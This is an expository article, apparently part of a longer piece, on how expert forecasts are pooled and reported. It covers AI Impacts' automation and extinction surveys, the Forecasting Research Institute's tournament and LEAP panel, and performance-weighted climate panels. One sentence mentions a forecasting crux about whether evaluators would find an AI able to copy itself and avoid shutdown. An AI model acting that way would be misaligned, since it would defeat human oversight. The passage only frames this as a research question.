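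Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the questions is right. The questions differ in more than one word, because only the task question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation question follows several others about particular jobs. A combined date also hides the 69-year gap, which is strong evidence that many researchers have no settled view. Portfolio's report on the 2024 survey still gives separate dates, 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

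The third change was to pool the curves by their median instead of their mean. Adamczewski rates the numerical effect as high but has very low confidence that the change is an improvement. He chose the median partly because it gives the same curve whether the analyst pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. The mean doesn't, and the mean of the years can be absurd. For tasks, the median answer for a 50 percent chance was 20 years and the mean was 1,310, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers.

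Finally, Adamczewski replaced the type of curve. The original, a gamma distribution, has two adjustable parameters, so it can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve turned this into 99.98 percent. Adamczewski used curves that match all three answers exactly, which requires having each person's answers. He is highly confident in this correction, but it barely affects the pooled result.

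| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 for occupations comes from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, which AI Impacts had reported as 2116.)

Nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from combining the questions. When the questions stay separate, Adamczewski's method gives almost the same 50 percent dates as the original. Using the median instead of the mean has more effect on the later dates. Under the original method, the chance for occupations doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843, because a mean can't get that high while more than a fifth of respondents' estimates stay near zero. Adding the occupation answers should make every date later, but the median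 more than offsets this at the 80 percent level, so the combined date is seven years earlier than the original date for tasks.

The widely quoted result of the survey is a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2047, while the reanalysis of the same survey puts the chance at 20 percent by 2048. Adamczewski therefore recommends reporting two points, 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103, along with the range of opinion. For occupations, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100 percent, so a figure in the middle describes few respondents. Part of the spread also comes from respondents answering differently worded questions.

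An outsider could have averaged the two published mean curves, but the median of a combined group can't be calculated from the medians of its parts.

### What outsiders can and cannot do with unnamed answers

The released answers also let readers try other pooling rules on the extinction question. The mean is more than three times the median, and the geometric mean of odds is undefined because some people answered 0 and others 100. An analyst could replace those answers with less extreme values, but the result would depend heavily on the values chosen. When Adamczewski tried this on the forecasts of full automation, the geometric mean came close to the ordinary mean only if he raised every probability below 10 percent to 10 and lowered every one above 90 percent to 90.

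If the released data keep each person's answers together, readers can also compare groups of respondents. AI Impacts did this to test whether worried researchers had inflated the result by being more willing to respond. Among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent. This is good evidence that the 5 percent median was not due to committed worriers, but weaker evidence that the groups agree, because groups can have the same median while their other answers differ. AI Impacts notes that people who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers. Comparing the share of each group that answered at least 10 percent would be a more sensitive test.

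Linked answers would also show how many people contradicted themselves by giving extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than all "extremely bad" outcomes together.

AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the probability refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment. Some respondents wrote comments that mention outcomes other than extinction, but because they are unnamed, nobody outside the project can ask a person who answered 70 percent which outcome they meant.

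Readers also cannot follow a person from one survey to the next, so they cannot tell whether the median on the general question doubled because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports at least even odds that by 2028 AI will be able to do several specific things, such as building a payment-processing site from scratch. Once the outcomes are known, outsiders could score the respondents and see whether the more accurate ones gave higher or lower risks of extinction. However, most questions went to only 5 to 50 percent of respondents, so each person made few testable forecasts. Because the respondents are unnamed, readers also could not use the scores to judge what a particular person says later.

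Respondents still have good reasons to want anonymity. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and many respondents have barely thought about the subject. If their answers were published with their names, they could be known for years for a quick guess of 0 or 70 percent. Some researchers already object to how others use the results. When AI Impacts asked people who declined the 2024 survey for their reasons, two of the twelve who replied said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI progress.

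Publishing names could also make the results less representative. About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not respond, and if naming drove away more of those with unpopular views, the answers would reflect the field less well, even though readers would know who gave each one. Removing names doesn't fully protect respondents either, because they are published authors whose employers and education are often easy to look up. The details that let outsiders compare groups can also help them identify who gave an answer.

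## The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys far fewer experts than AI Impacts, but it asks much more of each and records who gave each answer. It could therefore check whether people who forecast the near future well tend to give higher or lower estimates of AI risk.

### A tournament with two kinds of forecaster

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The experts came from several fields, and about 30 specialised in AI.

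The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later, each side also had to persuade the other. Participants wrote detailed reasons for their forecasts, could win prizes for good reasons, and typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

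The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but a forecast for 2100 can't be scored until that year. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend for such questions in *Improving judgments of existential risk*. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring higher the closer these predictions were. An expert who puts the risk of extinction at 40 percent can still score well by predicting that other experts will say 3 percent. The method therefore gives experts no reason to hide a high estimate, but it rewards them for knowing other people's opinions, and those who do may or may not be good at forecasting the future.

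### Why the organisers published two medians

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 2100:

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% (88 answered) | 0.38% (88 answered) |
| AI experts | 12% (30 answered) | 3% (29 answered) |

(Hadshar's post says that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, but since 88 superforecasters answered these questions, the two totals are probably the wrong way round.)

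A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity would die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. The groups were even further apart on nearer dates. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.02 percent, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Experts know the subject, while superforecasters have a record of accuracy, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. There was little evidence about whether subject knowledge or a forecasting record matters more for a forecast of the next 80 years. Separate medians for the two groups allowed readers to decide which to trust.

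A single median would also have depended on how many superforecasters and AI experts the organisers recruited. With 88 superforecasters and 29 experts, the median of all 117 answers on extinction would lie between the 30th and 59th lowest superforecaster answers, whatever the experts said. If the group sizes had been reversed, the experts' answers would have set that range instead.

Hadshar also reports medians for the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score. For extinction by 2100, these were 0.088 percent for 16 superforecasters and 0.24 percent for five experts, both far below the medians of the full groups. This resembles performance weighting, except that the test is how well people predict one another's forecasts. Because the median of five estimates is the middle one, the 0.24 percent is a single unnamed expert's estimate. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because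 they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts with one another.

### The spread inside each group

The institute posted the individual forecasts on GitHub, and an outside reader plotted them on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. About half of the superforecasters appear in one clump near zero on an ordinary chart, but the logarithmic chart shows that their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. For AI extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Since no probability can exceed 100 percent, the lowest was at most one in 100 billion.

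Two of the 29 AI experts gave far lower estimates than the rest. The others ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty, without clustering around the median of 3 percent. Their estimates for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. A group of 15 experts on existential risk in general came closest to agreement about 2100, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. They too were deeply divided about 2030.

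The median estimates of the AI experts and the superforecasters differ by a factor of eight, but estimates within each group differ by much more. A person's group is therefore a weak predictor of their estimate.

The factor of 100 billion matters less than the experts' disagreement about 2100. Few decisions would change if a risk were one in 100 billion instead of one in a million, and nobody has much basis for choosing between the two. The experts' estimates for 2100 differ by a much smaller ratio, but they range from a small risk to near certainty.

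The medians also don't show that the two groups partly agreed about priorities. Hadshar reports that both groups divided money and researchers' time among different risks, in three questions asked before and after the tournament. Both gave AI the largest share in every case but one. When superforecasters divided $50 billion after the tournament, assuming that nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, they gave more to nuclear risk than to AI.

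### What the reasons and conditional forecasts added

Each team summarised its members' main arguments. Some forecasters doubted that AI could kill everyone, because the logistics would be very hard and millions of people live in remote places. Others replied that there are many possible methods, such as engineered pathogens, and that an AI would need to succeed only once. Because these are team summaries, readers can't easily tell which arguments led to each person's estimate.

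Conditional forecasts, which ask for a probability on the assumption that something else happens, helped to show why the two groups disagreed. After the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median therefore fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so different views on when AGI will arrive seem to explain only part of the gap. The comparison is rough because the new question didn't mention AI as the cause of extinction.

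Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject, in a project it describes in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned experts. The organisers chose both groups because they disagreed strongly, so their medians don't represent superforecasters or experts in general.

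Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants attributed changes in their estimates to something other than the arguments. Lack of effort or understanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well.

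The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find an AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theoretical arguments. The concerned group would be reassured if no such AI were found, because AI would have progressed for years without developing these abilities.

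The institute calculated that one of the top cruxes would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of participants. Such questions are hard to find partly because, under probability theory, a person's current estimate should already be the average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is.

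Suppose sceptics who put the risk at 1 percent would move to 5.5 percent if the answer to a forecasting question were yes and 0.5 percent if it were no, while concerned participants at 20 percent would move to 29 or 19 percent. If both groups give a yes a 10 percent chance, the expected gap between them stays at 19 points, because it would grow to 23.5 points after a yes and shrink to 18.5 after a no. An answer can narrow the gap on average only if the groups disagree about how likely a yes is, or if it could make the sceptics the more worried group. In this project, differences over what would happen by 2030 explained little of the disagreement about 2100.

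Answers to other questions showed where the groups agreed and differed. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, with medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 for the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Some of the gap between the estimates for 2100 is therefore about timing and about which outcomes count, which the figures of 0.12 and 20 percent don't show on their own.

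The institute also found deeper differences. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's post suggests that this trust may come from their position rather than a general habit of thought, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen.

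### Did accurate forecasters give lower risks?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by September 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts an 8.6 percent chance.

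The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

Because the institute could link each person's answers, it could test whether accuracy on these questions went with any particular view of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's answers, had given lower estimates of extinction. Hadshar had considered this a possible reason to give low estimates more weight. The results so far don't support that reasoning, at least when accuracy means predicting events.

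The results don't show that accuracy is irrelevant either. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Questions like these may not separate good judgment from caution, and a score that combines forecasts of hydrogen prices and AI benchmarks may fail to identify people who understand AI especially well.

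The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, a far larger difference than any between the groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend. This is good evidence for using a median on short-range questions. The AI benchmarks also show the median's limits, because both groups erred in the same direction.

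### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute publishes the number of experts in each field and some details about their employers. For example, 20 of the 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

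Murphy and colleagues present the forecasts as medians and percentiles for whole groups, without attributing them to named experts. Their charts show the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles as well as the median, so readers see much more of the spread than they do for the MIT panel. For example, the experts estimated the probability that by 2040 AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. The median was 60 percent, with a quarter of the experts above 81 percent and another quarter below 30 percent.

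Only the institute can track an individual expert's answers across questions. It ties part of the panelists' pay to their accuracy and plans to repeat questions from the second year to see how individuals change their minds.

On questions where the experts could express their own uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the variation in forecasts to that uncertainty and 51 percent to disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10 percent of work hours and another expects 26 percent, each with a standard deviation of 8 points. The variance within each forecast is 8², or 64. The two forecasts are each 8 points from their average of 18, so the variance between them is also 64. The combined variance is 128, half of it from disagreement. Two experts who both expected 18 percent, with standard deviations of about 11.3 points, would produce the same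 combined variance without disagreeing. Readers therefore can't work out how much experts disagree from the variance of a pooled distribution, which is why the 51 percent figure is useful. But it summarizes many questions, so it doesn't show which ones divide the panel most.

An expert's field explains little of this disagreement. The institute compared the fields two at a time on questions about AI progress, and 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8 percent) were statistically significant, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. Breaking down the panel by type of employer may therefore reveal little about why experts disagree.

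### The catastrophe forecasts of 2026

In the panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the experts estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. As in the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
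|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, assuming rapid progress, was 15 percent. The institute also calculated what share of this risk each respondent attributed to AI, and the median share was 67 percent. Dividing the median AI risk of 10 percent by 15 percent happens to give the same figure, but the two calculations can give very different results. If three experts put AI risk at 1, 10 and 20 percent and total risk at 10, 15 and 80 percent, the medians are again 10 and 15 percent, but the experts' individual shares are 10, 67 and 25 percent, so the median share is 25 percent. Readers who have only the two group medians can't calculate the typical expert's share, because they don't know which answers came from the same expert.

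To combine the forecasts for slow and rapid progress into one overall risk, a reader would also need to know how likely each scenario is. The panel answered a different question in its first survey, although the results seemed to give these probabilities.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

In the first version of their paper, released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues had therefore reported a predicted share of votes as the probability of an event.

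The probability an expert gives a scenario can differ widely from the share of panelists the expert expects to choose it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and expects 95 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 15, or 23 percent. Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, giving rapid progress no chance, and still expect 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid."

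Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the mistake by comparing the paper's summary with the full question in its appendix. The institute corrected its forum post by 25 November and the paper by early December. According to the new text, the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The institute's researchers defended the question itself because, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, the institute can count votes and reward accurate predictions of them. They also argued that one misreported question does not undermine the paper's main findings. A critic suggested asking experts for both their own probability of rapid progress and a prediction of how the panel will vote.

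Readers could not have found this error from the individual answers, because each expert's three percentages added up to 100, as three probabilities would. They needed the wording of the question, which the institute had published. Wording can also change the answers, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and less than one in 10 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events.

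Individual answers matter more for a problem the correction could not fix. A superforecaster on the panel wrote that he had misread the question and given his own probability of rapid progress instead of predicting the vote, and others may have done the same. The 23 percent may therefore average the two kinds of answer. The panelists' written reasons could help separate them, because someone who discusses what AI will be able to do but not how the panel will vote may well have answered the wrong question. To check this, a reader would need each person's answer paired with their reasons, but not their name.

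## Climate experts shown side by side or weighted by test results

When MIT and AI Impacts pooled their experts' answers, they counted every expert equally. Climate researchers have long used two other approaches. Some report each expert's answers separately so that readers can compare them. Others pool the answers but give most of the weight to experts who did well on test questions.

### Keeping the experts apart

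For *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, Morgan and Keith (1995) interviewed climate scientists about climate sensitivity and plotted each expert's probability distribution separately. Climate sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles.

A year later, Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued against combining such answers at all. He wrote that analysts who find it hard to merge experts' opinions should take the difficulty as a warning and look for a different kind of analysis instead of a better formula. In his view, too much climate policy work prepared tools for a "benevolent world dictator" to weigh costs against benefits. In reality, many governments, cities and companies make the decisions, and climate change affects them very differently. That kind of cost-benefit analysis covers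 the whole problem and needs a single number at every step, as do the Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues propose for AI risk.

Analysts can avoid combining the experts by working through a decision once for each of them. Suppose a port must choose how to protect itself, and three experts put the chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre by 2100 at 5, 20 and 60 percent. A full-height wall costs $30 million now and prevents $100 million of damage if the sea rises that far. Stronger foundations, which let the port raise its existing wall later, cost $2 million and prevent $50 million. The expected gain is the probability times the damage prevented, minus the cost:

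| Estimate used | Full wall now | Stronger foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A, 5% | −$25 million | +$0.5 million |
| Expert B, 20% | −$10 million | +$8 million |
| Expert C, 60% | +$30 million | +$28 million |
| Mean, 28.3% | −$1.7 million | +$12.2 million |

Stronger foundations pay off under every expert's estimate. Even under C's estimate, their payoff is within $2 million of the full wall's, so the port can choose them without deciding which expert is right.

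If the ground makes new foundations impossible, the choice is harder. C's estimate favours the wall, while A's and B's favour doing nothing. The mean is narrowly against the wall, but would favour it if C had said 70 percent. The port's managers can see from the separate estimates that their decision depends on C's. They then have to judge C's reasons, pay for more research or wait, because nobody has given them one probability to act on.

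Interviews can show why experts are unsure, which a pooled temperature range does not. For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face. All of them ranked cloud feedbacks, the ways in which changes in clouds speed up or slow down warming, as the biggest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures. A government that wants narrower estimates could therefore start by funding research on clouds.

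Even when experts' judgments are shown separately, someone has to decide which experts to include. In the port's case, if a fourth expert said 1 percent, even the foundations would lose $1.5 million on that estimate. If the managers dismiss this expert as an eccentric, they in effect give the expert a weight of zero without testing anything.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to base such weights on evidence. His classical model, named for its resemblance to classical hypothesis testing, adds test questions from the experts' field to the study's main questions. In an early ice-sheet study, for example, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10.

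For each question, experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile to show how unsure they are of the answer, which they don't have to know. If they judge their uncertainty well, the true value should fall below the 5th percentile on 5 percent of the questions, between the 5th and the 50th on 45 percent, between the 50th and the 95th on 45 percent, and above the 95th on 5 percent.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the calibration score measures departures from this pattern. For *n* test questions, the organiser calculates

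2*n* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *p* is the expected share of true values in a band, *s* is the actual share, and the sum runs over the four bands. An empty band adds zero. The calibration score is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this large if the expert's percentiles were right. The organiser reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

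Suppose an expert answers ten test questions, and 0, 5, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in the four bands. The shares are 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which add 0, 0.053, −0.047 and 0.069 to the sum. Multiplying the total of 0.075 by 20 gives 1.5. Chance would produce 1.5 or more about 68 percent of the time, so the expert scores 0.68. For a second expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, the result is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002.

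| True values in the four bands | Values outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 4, 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

No one can score above 0.83 on ten questions, because ten values can't split exactly into 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. A ten-question test is also lenient. The third expert in the table gave "90 percent" ranges that miss the truth four times out of ten, but still scored above 0.05, a threshold statisticians often use. Even so, 73 percent of the 322 experts in studies from before 2006 scored below 0.05, according to Hanea and Nane.

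The calibration score counts how many true values fall in each band of an expert's ranges and ignores how close the expert's best guesses were. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts state the same ranges on ten questions, but one of them also gets four medians exactly right. An exact hit counts as falling in the band below the median, so this expert's counts across the four bands become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score drops from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into a gap like this, because both experts are well calibrated. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so the expert with the better guesses would get roughly half the weight of the other.

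### From scores to weights

An expert could get a good calibration score by stating very wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score, which is higher when an expert concentrates the probability in a small part of the scale. The scale covers all the experts' answers and the true value, plus a margin at each end. For one question, the information score is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *p* is again 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05 for the expert's four bands, and *r* is the share of the scale that each band covers. The organiser averages this score over the questions.

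On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who says 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who says 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. An expert who says 15, 17 and 75 also scores about 1.15, despite a much wider range, because that expert puts almost half of the probability between 15 and 17. The score also depends on the rest of the panel, because one expert's extreme answer widens the scale and makes everyone else look more informative.

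An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If the expert with a calibration score of 0.68 has an average information score of 0.55, the product is 0.37. If the expert with a calibration score of 0.002 has an information score of 1.15, the product is about 0.002, and the first expert gets more than 99 percent of the weight. The model is designed so that experts can't make up for bad calibration with narrow ranges. Calibration scores on a real panel can differ by a factor of millions, while information scores differ by a factor of about three.

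Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The cut-off is meant to keep experts honest, because with it they can maximise the weight they expect in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine the cut-off, so the organiser can use a conventional threshold or test different groups of experts. To do the latter, the organiser repeatedly drops the worst-calibrated expert and scores the pooled answers of the rest on the test questions, until only the best-calibrated expert is left, then keeps the group that scored best.

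The model averages the experts' whole distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead can produce a range that none of the experts believes in. For example, one expert might give 5, 15 and 25 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, while another with equal weight gives 40, 50 and 60. The averaged percentiles are 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, which suggests a 90 percent range from 22.5 to 42.5, but each expert sees only about a 13 percent chance that the truth lies in that range. Averaging the distributions keeps both experts' views and produces a curve with two humps.

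### The ice-sheet panel of 2018

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used the classical model to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea level. They held two workshops in early 2018, one in Washington with 13 experts and one near London with nine. The experts discussed the questions as a group and then answered alone, which took about six to eight hours.

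Each expert answered 16 test questions and gave three percentiles for each of 72 quantities: snowfall, meltwater runoff and the flow of ice into the sea, on three ice sheets, at four dates and for two levels of warming. The experts also estimated how the quantities depend on one another, for example how likely runoff is to be extremely high when ice flow is also extremely high. On the second day they saw preliminary pooled results and could revise their answers, but few did.

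As in the SaferAI model, the team calculated a total for each expert before pooling. This matters most for extreme outcomes. For 2300, with 5 °C of warming, the pooled 95th percentiles for the three ice sheets add up to 12.1 metres, but all three are unlikely to reach such extremes together. With the links between the ice sheets that the experts described, the 95th percentile for the total is 9.7 metres. It would be 8.2 metres if the ice sheets were independent.

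After removing two experts whose answers had problems, the team had calibration scores for 20, ranging from 0.52 down to about 0.00000001. An expert whose ranges missed 12 of the 16 true values, with six above the ranges and six below, would score about 0.00000003.

Eight experts cleared the cut-off of 0.01, and the other 12 got no weight. Bamber and colleagues list the eight weights in the paper's supplement. Experts 14 and 3, both from the Washington workshop, got 30 and 28 percent. The two from the London workshop who cleared the cut-off got 12 percent between them. A cut-off chosen to give the best score would have left only experts 14 and 3. The team chose 0.01 instead, partly to keep experts from both workshops, and the pooled score was barely lower.

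With 5 °C of warming, the main estimate of how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100 has a median of 51 cm and a 95th percentile of 178 cm. Including other causes, such as the expansion of water as it warms, brings the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise above two metres. Bamber and colleagues therefore recommend that planners consider rises of more than two metres this century.

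How much did the weights affect these numbers? The supplement compares them with equal weights for the same eight experts, and the team's briefing note to the experts describes an earlier trial in which two of nine experts received all the weight:

| Ice sheets' contribution by 2100 | Weights | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 panel, 5 °C warming | Equal, eight experts | 46 cm | 179 cm |
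| 2018 panel, 5 °C warming | By performance, eight experts | 43 cm | 170 cm |
| Earlier trial, 3 °C warming | Equal, all nine experts | 58 cm | 112 cm |
| Earlier trial, 3 °C warming | By performance, two experts | 31 cm | 72 cm |

(The 2018 figures are about 8 cm lower than the headline results because they leave out the rate at which the ice sheets were already losing mass in 2000–2010.)

The weights given to the eight selected experts hardly affected the results for 2100. In the earlier trial, dropping seven of the nine experts cut the median almost in half. Which experts are included can therefore matter much more than how they are weighted. The 2018 comparison can't show the effect of the cut-off because both versions leave out the same 12 experts.

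Experts with good calibration scores can still hold different pictures of how the world works, which is the kind of disagreement Keith had in mind. The team asked all 22 experts what caused recent ice loss. For Greenland, 18 blamed mainly or entirely outside influences such as climate change. For West Antarctica, seven thought the cause was largely natural variability, seven thought outside influences mattered more, and eight considered the two equally important. A pooled curve for West Antarctica blends these theories, but the supplement also charts the eight weighted experts' separate estimates for 2300, so a planner can compare them with the pooled result. An organiser can publish a weighted estimate and still let readers work through a decision one expert at a time.

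### Who can trace an answer to a person

Hanea and Nane list scrutability, meaning that others can examine how a result was produced, among the four principles behind the classical model. They recommend that organisers publish all their test questions. In the ice-sheet study, the organisers could trace much more of how the results were produced than the public can.

Knowing who had given each answer let the team find mistakes. One expert at the London workshop confirmed, when asked, that they had defined snowfall, runoff and ice flow differently from the questionnaire. A Washington expert had misread the baseline, and the team could not review the answers with this person in time. These were the two experts the team removed.

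A third problem, raised during the London workshop, was that some of the ice that flows off Antarctica already sits below sea level, so it adds less to the sea than its full volume. The team asked all 22 experts how they had dealt with this, and four had counted the full volume. One of the four was heavily weighted, so the team corrected that expert's Antarctic figures. An organiser with only a list of unlabelled numbers could not have asked the experts about this or known that one of the four mistakes mattered far more than the others.

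Readers get the names of all 22 participants, grouped by workshop, and a table of scores and weights by expert number. The team also put the experts' responses online. In the terms used for AI panels, the scores and weights are visible and linkable but not attributable. Readers can see that expert 14 had 30 percent of the weight, but not which of the 13 Washington participants was expert 14.

Scores are reported without names because few leading scientists would volunteer for a test if a score of 0.00000001 might be published under their name. Even with numbers in place of names, five of the 31 people invited did not want to take part. A low score also doesn't mean that someone is a bad scientist. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024) point out in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* that an expert can have a high scientific reputation and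 still judge uncertainty badly.

But without names, the public can't check whether Experts 14 and 3, who had 58 percent of the weight between them, were close collaborators or had built their views on the same computer model. If so, their agreement would count for less. The team tried to avoid inviting several people from the same research group, which reduces this risk.

### Do performance weights give better estimates?

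Hanea and Nane compared the two kinds of weights in 63 studies that had at least ten test questions. With performance weights, the pooled estimate had a clearly better calibration score in 32 studies and a worse one in five. In the other 26, the difference was too small to matter. Performance weights also gave more informative estimates in the great majority of studies. However, Hanea and Nane scored the performance weights on the same questions used to set them, which gives those weights an advantage.

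A fairer test uses some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to score the pooled estimate. Bamber and colleagues report that performance weights also do better on such tests, in both calibration and information. These tests use very little data, though. If a study has ten test questions and half of them are used to set the weights, only five are left to check the result.

Sceptics can also object that the differences between experts' scores may be only luck, which would make weights based on them worthless. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested this possibility, which they call the random expert hypothesis, on 49 studies. They calculate that if they rejected it in all 49, they should expect to be wrong in about ten. So some experts really were better at judging uncertainty in most of the studies, but in perhaps a fifth the weights may have reflected only luck.

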